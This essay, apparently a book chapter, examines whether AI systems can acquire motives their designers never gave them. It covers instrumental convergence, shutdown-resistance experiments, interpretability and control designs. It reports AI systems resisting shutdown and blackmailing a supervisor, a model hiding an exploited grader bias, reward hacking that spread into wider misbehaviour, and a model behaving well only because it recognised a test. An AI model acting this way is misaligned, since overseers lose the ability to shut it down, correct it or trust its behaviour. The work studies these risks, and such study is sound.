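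Pinker thinks people link intelligence with ambition because they generalise from their own species. Human intelligence evolved through natural selection, as people competed for mates and scarce resources, so it developed alongside a desire to beat rivals. LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued much the same in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are clever and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they had no need to acquire a survival instinct.

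This is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes intelligent and then decides to rule the world. The comparison with animals is less useful on the question of survival, because the animals differ in how much they seek dominance but all try to avoid being killed.

Pinker also rejects the more careful claim that any intelligent system must protect itself because it cannot reach its goal if it no longer exists. He said that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and that nobody would buy a phone that whined and refused orders as its battery ran down. A bee that stings an intruder dies, because evolution has programmed it to preserve the colony rather than itself.

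Both examples show that complex systems don't always preserve themselves, but neither is much like the machines in dispute. The phone does not choose between plans, so it cannot prefer one in which it stays dry. The bee gives up its life to drive off whoever is interfering with the colony, so its indifference to death does little to make interfering safer. Someone who wants to stop a machine needs to know whether it will defend its goal, and surviving is only one way to do that.

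Russell also relies on Hume. His 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* cites Bostrom's version of the idea, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Intelligence alone therefore does not make a machine ambitious or kind. A self-driving car that becomes a better driver, for example, will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing, but Russell replied that understanding them would not give it a reason to avoid them.

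Pinker thinks that reasoning can take people some way towards morality. Someone who needs to persuade others cannot insist that only their own interests count, because everyone else can say the same, so people who argue with each other are pushed towards something like the Golden Rule. But this pressure comes from needing other people's cooperation, so it would be weakest on a machine powerful enough to do without that cooperation.

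### How a harmless goal can lead to self-protection

The main objection to premise 1 is that a machine can acquire motives as a by-product of the goal it was given. In a 2008 conference talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal (transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, 2009). He said that his argument did not depend on what the goal was or how the system was built.

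Omohundro's example is a robot whose only goal is to play and win chess games. It ranks possible futures by how many games it wins in them. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so a future in which it stays plugged in usually ranks higher. If the robot can foresee the unplugging and prevent it, doing so becomes part of the best plan, even if nobody has given the robot a fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to his friends.

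Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with almost any other goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, uses the same chess robot to derive several more. Money and computing power would improve its chess, so its plans might include robbing banks and breaking into computers. Copies of itself in other places would be insurance against its destruction. It would also resist an engineer who tried to add checkers to its goals, because it would then play less chess.

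Omohundro assumes that the machine ranks futures and picks the best. He defends this with a theorem from economics that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles and never be satisfied. A machine able to improve itself would have reason to remove such inconsistencies. This is plausible as a long-run tendency, but it doesn't establish that any existing system ranks futures consistently.

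In Russell's version, a robot fetches coffee and cannot do so if it is switched off. Suppose it scores 100 points for delivering a cup and nothing for anything else, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. If it sets out at once, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it disables the switch first, it loses 1 point for the delay but is certain to deliver the coffee, so it scores 99. The second plan has the higher expected score, although neither the switch nor the robot's survival is part of the objective.

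More generally, let V be the value of the unfinished task, p the chance that someone will stop the robot, and c the cost of preventing this. Prevention is the better plan whenever

pV > c

In the example, pV is 10 and c is 1. The argument fails once the coffee is on the table, because V is then zero and the robot has no reason to guard its switch. It also fails if the switch is out of reach, because c is then in effect infinite. So Russell overstates the case when he writes that a machine will have goals such as self-preservation as subgoals of any objective people build in. Many objectives will produce such goals in many circumstances, which is enough to cast doubt on premise 1.

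The blog post *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that a program's goals have no meaning outside its search space, the set of options its makers defined. On this view, it makes no sense to suppose that a chess program would pursue its goal by anything other than chess moves, however much computing power it gets. This is true of a program that can only make chess moves, but not of Omohundro's robot, which can act in the room where it is plugged in. The objection is therefore mainly a reason to keep a machine's options narrow.

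### The 2019 exchange

LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook in September 2019, and an argument followed in the comments. Russell put the coffee example in mathematical form, as a model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best solution includes pressing the button, Russell wrote, however small the chance of interference, and although nobody has put in any hatred or desire for power. (Strictly, pressing the button must also cost nothing, or the chance has to be large enough to justify the cost.)

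LeCun answered that the robot's interest in survival would disappear once it had brought the coffee. He thought people would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent not to leave themselves a way to add more later. If all that failed, he said, people could attack the machine physically or build a second one solely to defeat it.

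Zador doubted that killing people would be the best plan for any realistic robot, because people would retaliate. He argued that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell said that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the outcomes he wanted to avoid.

Zador was in effect saying that c is high, which is surely true for a robot much weaker than people. But c falls as a machine becomes more capable, so his reply is least reassuring about a superintelligence. Resisting shutdown can also be much easier than violence.

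LeCun's safeguard terms work by adding a penalty. If the coffee robot loses 50 points for disabling the switch, that plan scores only 49, so the robot fetches the coffee right away for an expected score of 90. Omohundro would agree. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and its remedies include giving machines cooperative goals. LeCun and Omohundro therefore disagree more about how hard the remedy is to apply than about the logic.

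A penalty for tampering with the switch may be too small to deter the robot. Suppose the robot will serve an office for a year and still has 1,000 cups to deliver, worth 100,000 points. A 10 per cent chance of permanent shutdown then lowers its expected score by 10,000 points, so a penalty of 50 would not deter it. The designers could make the penalty enormous or turn it into an absolute rule, but they would also have to decide what it covers. If it covers only tampering with the switch, the robot delivering one cup could lock the kitchen door to keep people away. If this worked and took 2 points off its score, it would score 98. The designers could add doors to the list, but they would then face Russell's general problem of objectives that leave something out.

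LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Otherwise, he asked, why do orangutans not try to dominate? His claim may well be true of animals that plan only a little way ahead. But in Omohundro's argument, an instrumental goal is as strong as whatever depends on it, and more depends on it when a machine plans further ahead.

LeCun conceded that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that people must be able to change a machine's objective when bad effects appear. Zador agreed that aligning machines with human values is important and unsolved, but thought that talk of killer robots distracted from more serious issues. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, agreed with him that people have much more control over machines than over one another. But Bengio was not certain that people could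 solve the alignment problem, and he suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell was not.

Russell conceded the least, though he acknowledged that Facebook had been able to reset its objective after choosing the wrong one. In the thread, Russell himself said that click-through was the wrong objective, but he later attributed the remark to LeCun. LeCun called the episode unremarkable.

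By the end, LeCun thought they might be divided over the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine with a bad objective that nobody could change. He considered the risk low because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly, whereas laws can only reward or punish people from outside. If the argument in Omohundro's checkers example is right, a capable machine with a strong objective already has a reason to stop people from editing it, even if nobody designed the objective to resist change.

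### How much the argument proves

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has turned the coffee example into a theorem. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Thornley imagines an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or stop anyone from pressing it. The agent meets some standard conditions of rational choice and cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If it prefers the expected outcome of staying on to that of being off, it will reliably stop anyone from pressing the button. If it has the opposite preference, it will press the button itself.

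David Thorstad, also a philosopher, accepts the theorem but doubts that it applies once people have asked the machine to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Likewise, a machine might prefer to keep working and yet prefer to stop if someone asks. The request is also evidence that something has gone wrong, so it might change what the machine expects to happen if it carries on. Some proposed designs depend on this.

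He makes a similar point about Omohundro's kind of argument. Survival may help with one of a machine's goals without helping with all of them together, because the others may include respect for what people want. If the machine's actions were leading to a catastrophe, many of its goals would suffer too. Anyone who concludes that machines will resist shutdown even then has to show that the machines care little about people, or that something else outweighs that concern.

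Thorstad is right that the argument needs this extra premise. Russell's robot ignores the human because Russell wrote an objective that contains only coffee. But Thorstad is disputing the claim that it is hard to build a competent machine that people could shut down before a catastrophe. The much weaker claim that a machine can have a motive nobody gave it would undermine Premise 1, and the coffee robot already has such a motive. Thorstad's dog comes from a long line of animals whose owners could get rid of the ones that bit. Whether training gives an AI system a comparable willingness to stop is a separate question.

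### Aims that training leaves open

LeCun and Zador are right that AI systems have not gone through natural selection, but training is also a kind of selection. Gradient descent strengthens whatever behavior scores well, whether or not the developers intended it. Training does not reward survival as such, so there is little reason to expect AI systems to fear death. But it does reward finishing tasks despite obstacles, and a system could treat being switched off partway through a task as one of them.

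Training also scores what a system does, not why it does it. A system that aims to help people and one that aims to win their approval may give the same answers throughout training, and so get the same scores. If the two aims later conflict, the developers might discover that the system has an aim they never chose.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, whose work Thorstad describes, have formalised a version of this worry. They suppose that an agent comes to pursue a reward function, a rule that assigns points to situations, and that this rule produces ideal behaviour in every situation met during training. Many rules would do this, but they assign different points to situations that never came up. Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or go on to states that it can keep returning to. For any rule that favours shutdown, swapping the points for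 being off with those for one of these states gives a rule that favours carrying on, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. With nine such states, at most about one rule in ten would favour shutdown. If all the rules are equally likely, the agent will probably resist shutdown.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who has never seen an albino snake will normally leave an unattended one alone, because they already know about theft. He argues that AI systems also learn general features of situations, so one that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This seems right, and it seriously weakens the calculation. But he grants that systems do not always behave well in unfamiliar situations, and he welcomes proposals to give them more experience of shutdown requests during training. A system that has learned both to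 finish its work and to obey instructions could apply either lesson to a shutdown request. Researchers cannot yet read such motives reliably from a network's internals, so they have had to run tests.

### Tests of shutdown resistance

Thorstad describes a 2025 test in which Anthropic gave its Claude 4 model access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. A forum post, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, adds that models in Anthropic's experiments sometimes resorted to blackmail when the only threat they faced was replacement, and that explicit safety warnings did not reliably prevent harmful behaviour.

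Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a less dramatic test, which Thorstad calls the most comprehensive so far. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each new one. Partway through, they told the model that its next request would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

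How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on what else the researchers told them. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the researchers made clear that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. When they said that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others, the figure fell to 2 per cent.

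The models may have been trying to survive, or they may have been trying to finish the maths under conflicting instructions. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports the second explanation. The company's researchers examined the written reasoning of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same kind of test, and concluded that it resisted in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting when they made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. Thorstad reports that three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers said they would wipe the models out and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more, so this is fairly strong evidence that survival was not the motive in this test.

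But ambiguous instructions don't explain all of these results. The 67 per cent for Grok 4 came after an instruction that most people would find clear. The blackmail is even harder to attribute to unclear wording, although the forum post reports that in simple scenarios models complied every time if the instructions contained no conflict between goals.

Imitation might account for some of the blackmail. Language models learn from human writing, including many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. The scenario resembled a thriller, with an adulterous supervisor, a deadline and compromising emails, and the model may have continued the plot. This explanation fits the maths test less well, since that test has hardly any plot. If the model was imitating fiction, it had no lasting wish to survive, but a system that acted out the same story with a real email account would still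 do damage.

Thorstad notes that the maths test was a single study of a single task with no harm at stake, that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and that clearer instructions mostly solved the problem. These are good reasons not to infer that AI systems will resist shutdown during a catastrophe. The models also date from 2025, so their exact rates of resistance are a poor guide to the systems that have replaced them.

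The results are still a problem for the view that a machine has only the motives its designers give it. Nobody had asked the models to protect themselves, yet some of them got round a shutdown that would have interrupted their harmless task, much as Omohundro's argument predicts. The results also support LeCun's reply, since an added instruction usually outweighed the tendency. But the instruction had to be worded correctly, and a person who urgently needs to stop a machine may not have time to find the right wording. Even with the strongest instruction, shutdown failed 2 per cent of the time, which would be far too often for the brakes on a car.

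### What survives of the first premise

Premise 1 is true as a claim about causes. Every motive that these arguments and tests describe can be traced to people's choice of an objective, a training method or a set of instructions. There is no good evidence that intelligence by itself produces a lust for power, and Pinker and LeCun were right to say so when many people assumed that it does.

The claim that a machine has only the motives its designers give it is false if it means that the machine has only the motives they intend. A machine can acquire a motive because it helps with an assigned task, or because training happened to reward it, and the designers may learn of it only when the machine acts on it. They can often counteract such a motive, but only if they know about it. The engineers in premise 3 therefore cannot just check a machine against its specification, because the specification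 may not include the motives they most need to find.

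## Whether a trained AI system is a black box

If a machine's specification may omit its most dangerous motives, engineers could look for them in the machine itself. Premise 3 would be much easier to believe if developers could inspect a trained network the way a mechanic checks a car for worn brake pads. Critics doubt that developers can do this, because they regard such a network as a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that something "fiendishly complex" happens inside AI systems, which people can neither fully explain nor predict. He found this scary whether or not the systems are sentient.

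Other researchers call the same networks white boxes, with good reason. The phrase "black box" conflates four abilities, and a developer can have some without the others.

### Reading, changing, explaining and predicting

Anyone who holds a network's weights can read or change any of them, and can read every intermediate number the network computes on the way to an answer. Explaining the network's behaviour is harder, because it means describing what those numbers do in enough detail to answer questions such as why the network chose one word rather than another. Predicting the network's behaviour means knowing what it will do in situations nobody has tried.

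Understanding a device doesn't always help someone change it. In an old-fashioned thermostat, two strips of metal bend as the room warms up and trip a switch. Most people could understand this in half a minute, but if the dial were broken, they would still be stuck with the last temperature it was set to. Conversely, someone could learn to get useful results from a sealed box with a hundred knobs on the outside by turning them, without ever finding out what was inside.

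Developers can read and change everything in their own networks, but they can explain only a few pieces of behaviour. They can predict fairly well how a model will handle requests like those common in its training and testing, but much less well how it will act in unfamiliar situations. In the shutdown experiments, for example, the researchers learned how much the wording of an instruction affected Grok 4's behaviour by running the test, not by studying the weights.

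### The white-box argument

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. They compare training an AI system to raising a child. A parent cannot see which of a child's 86 billion neurons are firing or adjust the connections between them, so parents rely on praise, punishment and example. These tools are crude, and children sometimes do the exact opposite of what their parents want, yet most people turn out reasonably decent. In their view, developers have a much better tool, because gradient descent calculates how to change every weight in a network to bring its behaviour closer to what they want.

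A network with only two weights is enough to show one step. Suppose it scores emails for rudeness:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let x₁ be the number of insults in the email and x₂ the number of exclamation marks. Their weights, w₁ and w₂, both start at 0.5. An email with two insults and one exclamation mark scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, but a human rater gave it 1, so the error is 0.5. If the loss is the square of the error, the gradient for each weight is twice the error times that weight's input, so it is 2 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. With a step size η of 0.05, the computer subtracts 0.1 from w₁ and 0.05 from w₂. The weights are now 0.4 and 0.45, so the email scores 1.25 and the error has halved to 0.25.

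The arithmetic did not require the computer or the person running it to know what insults are, and it works the same way on a trillion weights. A critic took the white-box argument to be about interpretability, the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Pope replied that the argument has almost nothing to do with interpretability and holds even if the developers have no idea how the system works inside. Belrose, who led interpretability research at the AI group EleutherAI, described interpretability as icing on the cake.

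Belrose and Pope also think it would be very hard for a network to hide a plot from gradient descent. A secret plan to kill people does nothing to improve the network's ratings, so training would reuse the circuitry behind the plan for something that does. Developers can also run the same experiment on a network thousands of times, resetting its memory after each run, which psychologists can't do with people.

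They find support for this in the human brain, whose built-in reward system adjusts its own circuits directly. The system's signals must be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it reliably gives people empathy and parental feelings. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that a simple solution is not much use while nobody knows what it is. The ratings developers use in training reflect adults' preferences, and he thinks these preferences differ from inborn drives about as much as someone's sense of humour differs from the hormones and brain signals behind laughter. He might agree that ratings capture adult preferences well, but he thinks that claim needs its own argument.

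### Whether changing a network is enough

Some of the replies are about what counts as a "white box". In an online exchange with Belrose, a critic imagined giving a software engineer a terabyte of compiled code. Compiling turns a program that people can read into machine instructions, and usually strips out the names and comments that explain what each part is for. The engineer could look at every bit, run the program one step at a time and change any part of it, but would probably still call it closer to a black box than a white one. The critic also described someone who could take a suitcase full of money from a dumpster for free, but walks past because they don't know it is there.

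Belrose answered that compiled code is much harder to reshape than a network. A developer can calculate how a small change in each weight will affect a network's output, and can therefore train it to do something else. If Belrose suspected that a bad model survived underneath the new training, a fresh network could learn from text generated by the retrained model, though this would take a lot of computing power. The critic thought this missed the point, because a network can be easy to reshape and still be hard to understand.

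The critic was right about what the terms mean in ordinary English. Belrose was right that developers can view and adjust every weight in a model, and that nobody has this ability over a brain. Byrnes proposed that everyone stop using the terms "black box" and "white box". He hoped both sides could agree that developers have this access, and that they might still need decades to explain why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana". By contrast, he wrote, if an aeroplane tended to pitch left in thin air, its designers could probably work out why quite quickly.

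The main question is whether people can make a network safe by changing it when they can't explain it. They probably can if the flaw shows up in training, because bad answers then raise the loss and training changes the weights to reduce it. The rudeness scorer shows what can go wrong when the flaw doesn't show up. Weights of 0.5 and 0 would give the example email exactly the right score, and so would weights of 0 and 1. The first pair counts only insults and the second counts only exclamation marks, so an email that reads "Happy birthday!" would score 0 with the first pair and 1 with the second. If every email in training had two exclamation marks for every four insults, both pairs would have the same loss, and gradient descent wouldn't favor either.

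The same arithmetic limits the claim about hidden plots. Suppose the scorer has a third weight, attached to an input that is zero in every training email. The gradient for that weight is twice the error times zero, so training never changes it, even if it would cause bad behaviour later. Belrose and Pope could fairly reply that a large network has few idle weights, because most are used in many tasks, and that many developers also use methods that shrink unused weights. But the weights behind a plot need not be idle, because good behaviour during training could be part of the plot, and training scores only behaviour. Belrose and Pope think gradient descent would tend to produce an honest system because it is simpler. That is plausible, but nobody can yet measure this kind of simplicity well enough to rely on it.

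Nate Soares, then a prominent critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared their confidence to that of someone who has bred squirrels to reproduce and sees no sign of birth control. Squirrels are not clever enough to invent it, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what cleverer squirrels would do. Pope called such analogies useless, because evolution and gradient descent work so differently that a result in one gives no reason to expect the same result in the other. He and Belrose also argued that a network absorbs human values easily, and so would acquire them before it became dangerous. Pope has a point about the analogy, but Soares's worry holds without it. Good behaviour in a weak system may not be evidence of good behaviour in a strong one, as the email example suggests.

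Byrnes objected that the essay assumes future systems will resemble today's language models. He expects the most powerful ones to work more like brains and to keep changing their own weights as they think, so a system would soon differ slightly from the one its developers had tested. Belrose denied that the argument depends on language models, and suggested letting the system learn during the tests to see what happens. This would help if the tests lasted long enough and covered the kinds of things the system would learn later. If future systems do resemble language models, Byrnes finds many of the optimistic claims plausible, but also the pessimistic ones. Even then, he would worry that competition might keep developers from using a solution that worked.

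### Grown rather than crafted

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares worked, made the pessimistic case to a wider public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that developers grow modern AI systems rather than crafting them. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights, but not the finished weights or how these produce the system's behaviour.

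Belrose and Pope could accept nearly all of this, since their argument requires a good training process but doesn't require anyone to understand the resulting system. They would add that training is directed at what people want, while a gardener has to accept much of what a seed provides. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training is directed only at behaviour during training, that a great many possible systems would behave that way, and that most of them would want something strange.

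In an earlier essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argues that the understanding may not arrive on its own. He thinks the fastest way to build more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. He also expects that a real science of artificial minds would make AI more powerful well before it made it safe, and that without such a science no institution could reliably tell real safety solutions from fake ones. The incentive he describes is real, because a company can sell a model it doesn't understand. But some companies also pay for research on understanding their models, and since 2023 that research has made more progress than the pessimists might have led people to expect.

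### What researchers have managed to explain

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the answer, while another determined that its last digit was 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A developer who relied on that description would therefore have misunderstood how the model reached its answer. Lindsey's team said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

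In the same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested more directly whether people can find a bad motive. They trained a model to believe that the automatic graders used in its training had certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate and advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know this then examined the model. Three found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. The successful teams could search the training data as well as read the weights, so the result does not show that the weights alone would have been enough.

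Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, went further with a method they call the Jacobian lens, which they used mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. Every layer updates a long list of numbers, and the model reads its next word off the final list. The lens estimates which words a list partway through is preparing the model to use, either at once or later in the text. To do so, the researchers calculate a table J for each layer:

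J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the list of numbers at that layer and h_final is the list at the end. The fraction is how much each final number would change if each number at the earlier layer changed slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand passages of text to capture what a pattern generally leads the model to write, not just its effect in one sentence. Multiplying h by J gives an estimate of the final list, which the model's own last step converts into a ranking of words that a person can read.

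In one test, the researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but they used the lens to find it partway through the calculation. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. A similar change from France to China switched the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. This is good evidence that the words are part of the model's reasoning and not a by-product of it. It also makes Byrnes's estimate of decades look too pessimistic for some questions, though the lens doesn't show how the model gets from webs to spiders.

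To find out how much these readable patterns matter, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of a concept into the part the lens can read and the remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and swapped either part for the matching part of a different concept. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder.

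Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers, reports that deleting the readable patterns reduced the model's success at multi-step reasoning to nearly zero. The model could still write fluently and pick facts out of a passage. Anthropic adds that this arrangement emerged during training, without anyone designing or programming it. This is much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but it is more encouraging that researchers could find the arrangement afterwards. Anthropic has released its code, and *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes an attempt to reproduce a small example on an open model.

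The lens misses a great deal. The readable part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity at any layer. Readings from the first third of the network are mostly noise, and the basic version finds only concepts that fit in a single token. Well-practised skills also bypass the readable part. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French but continued it in fluent Spanish. If training had turned some harmful behaviour into a similar routine, the lens might not reveal it.

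### Using the lens to look for bad motives

When Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model with the hidden preference for chocolate recipes, the words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 readings even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model without the secret objective. Another experimental model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, which had led to wider misbehaviour that nobody had directly trained. When someone asked it for ordinary code, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began to answer.

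These results are impressive, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with both models and counted words they had chosen to fit the flaw. An engineer looking for an unknown flaw would have to read long lists of words and decide which ones suggested a problem. The word "trick" might also turn up in a model with no such flaw that was writing about magic.

The cheating model is also a small test of what Belrose and Pope claim about gradient descent. Its makers later gave it safety training, in which gradient descent corrected its behaviour in conversation but left much of the misbehaviour in place on longer programming tasks. As Belrose and Pope would probably point out, including more of those tasks might have made the training work better, but the developers would have had to know that they were needed.

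In one case the lens cast doubt on a reassuring test result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in a test scenario where some earlier Claude models had. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails, which suggests that it had recognised the scenario as staged. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the corresponding patterns, the model sometimes blackmailed someone. Suppressing them may have disturbed the model in other ways, so its good behaviour may not have depended entirely on recognising the test. But if it depended on this even partly, anyone who watched only the model's behaviour would have thought it safer than it was.

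Gurnee and colleagues also predicted from their explanation that, if the model reasons with words it is ready to say, training it in what to say about its principles should affect what it does when nobody asks. They took ten thousand partly finished tasks, interrupted each with a question such as what the most honest course would be, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on good answers. The model then behaved measurably better on tasks without any interruption. Deleting the new patterns produced by the training undid most of the improvement. This is roughly how an engineer would like to work, using an understanding of the machine to choose a change and then testing whether the change worked for the expected reason.

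Developers also read the reasoning that many models write before answering, but OpenAI reported in its September 2026 document *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* that this model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Developers may therefore have to rely more on methods for reading a network's internal numbers.

### Artefacts that nobody understands

People have long made useful things that they could not explain, so a designed artefact can be a black box, even though examples such as aeroplanes and bridges may suggest that people must understand whatever they design. Byrnes gives the example of a cabbage bred to need less water, whose stalks turn out to be a strange colour. Finding out why could take the breeder decades.

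A sheepdog is a similar case. Breeders produced it on purpose by choosing which dogs could mate, without reading a gene or knowing how a dog's brain controls herding. They could still predict fairly well what a puppy would grow up to do, because they had known its parents and many dogs like it. Breeders have less access to a dog's inner workings than developers have to a network's, but far more experience of how the dog is likely to behave.

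Drugs show how far people can get with testing alone. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not publish the explanation of how it works until 1971. In the meantime, doctors relied on what they saw it do to their patients, which they could do because aspirin has the same effect whether or not anyone is studying it. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one. Developers also replace their models every few months, so people never get the seventy years of experience with one model that doctors had with aspirin before anyone could explain it.

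The closest comparison is probably a circuit that Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced in 1996. He wanted a chip that could tell two musical tones apart. He had a computer find the circuit by trying random variations on a reconfigurable chip, keeping the ones that worked best and varying them again over thousands of rounds. The final circuit did the job well. Thompson could read and change every switch setting, but he struggled to explain how the circuit worked. A few of its components had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. It also did worse when he loaded the same design onto a different part of the chip, apparently because it depended on physical quirks of the original spot.

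A designed artefact can therefore also be a black box. Thompson made his circuit for a purpose and was responsible for it, as Bryson would say an AI company is for its model, but that did not mean he knew how it worked or where it would fail. Engineers who want to rely on premise 3 therefore need evidence about the particular system they have built. For now, they can get some of that evidence by examining the system's internals, but the rest has to come from tests, which the system may recognise as tests.

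## Designs meant to keep a superintelligent machine under control

Engineers who find a flaw in a machine need a better design to replace it, so premise 3 assumes that a controllable design exists. LeCun, Russell and Bengio have each proposed one. LeCun's machine would check every plan against fixed limits before acting. Russell's would be unsure what people want, which would give it a reason to let them switch it off. Bengio's would answer questions and have no goals of its own.

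### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, called for machines that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training that developers give a language model to improve its behaviour, and LeCun thinks it cannot make such a model controllable. He supports this with a short calculation. A language model writes one token after another. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

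P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, an answer of 1,000 tokens will be correct about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens almost never. But the formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models now finish programming tasks that take a skilled person hours, which would be very unlikely if that were true. LeCun's better complaint, reported by Digital Watch, is that a prompt is a weak way to specify an objective, because what the model does with it depends entirely on how it was trained.

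In his own design, the objective is a separate part of the machine. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts which states would follow from a sequence of actions. The machine imagines many such sequences and searches for the one that solves

minimise T, subject to G(sₜ) ≤ g for every step t

Here T measures how poorly the plan does the task, for example by how long it takes. sₜ is the state the world model predicts after step t, G is the predicted harm in that state, and g is the most harm the guardrail allows.

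Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver a blood sample, and its designers score harm from 0 to 1. Plan A goes through a crowded waiting room, takes 5 minutes and has a predicted harm of 0.20. Plan B uses the service lift, takes 8 minutes and has a predicted harm of 0. If the guardrail allows at most 0.05, it excludes plan A, and the robot takes the lift.

LeCun's slides show guardrails as costs that the machine adds to the cost of the task, but he told TIME that the machine could not produce an output that broke them. As in the coffee robot example, the machine might still choose plan A if the added cost is too small, whereas a strict limit rules out that plan however much time it saves.

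LeCun's design has an advantage over training alone because the machine would check its plans even in unfamiliar situations, where a language model's good habits may not carry over. LeCun describes the method as identical to model predictive control, which engineers have long used to keep chemical plants within safe temperatures and pressures. It works well there because the engineers know the plant's physics and can measure what they want to limit.

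People also plan at several levels, and LeCun wants machines to do the same. His example is a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level of the plan is to go to the airport and catch a plane, and a lower level covers how to reach the street and find a taxi. LeCun would put guardrails at every level, which seems sensible, because "go to the airport" doesn't include enough detail to predict whether the taxi will hit anyone.

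### How a guardrail could fail

Suppose the world model misjudges the crowd and predicts a harm of 0.03 for plan A. The plan passes the guardrail, and the robot chooses it because it is faster. The guardrail has worked as designed, but it limits only the harm that the machine predicts.

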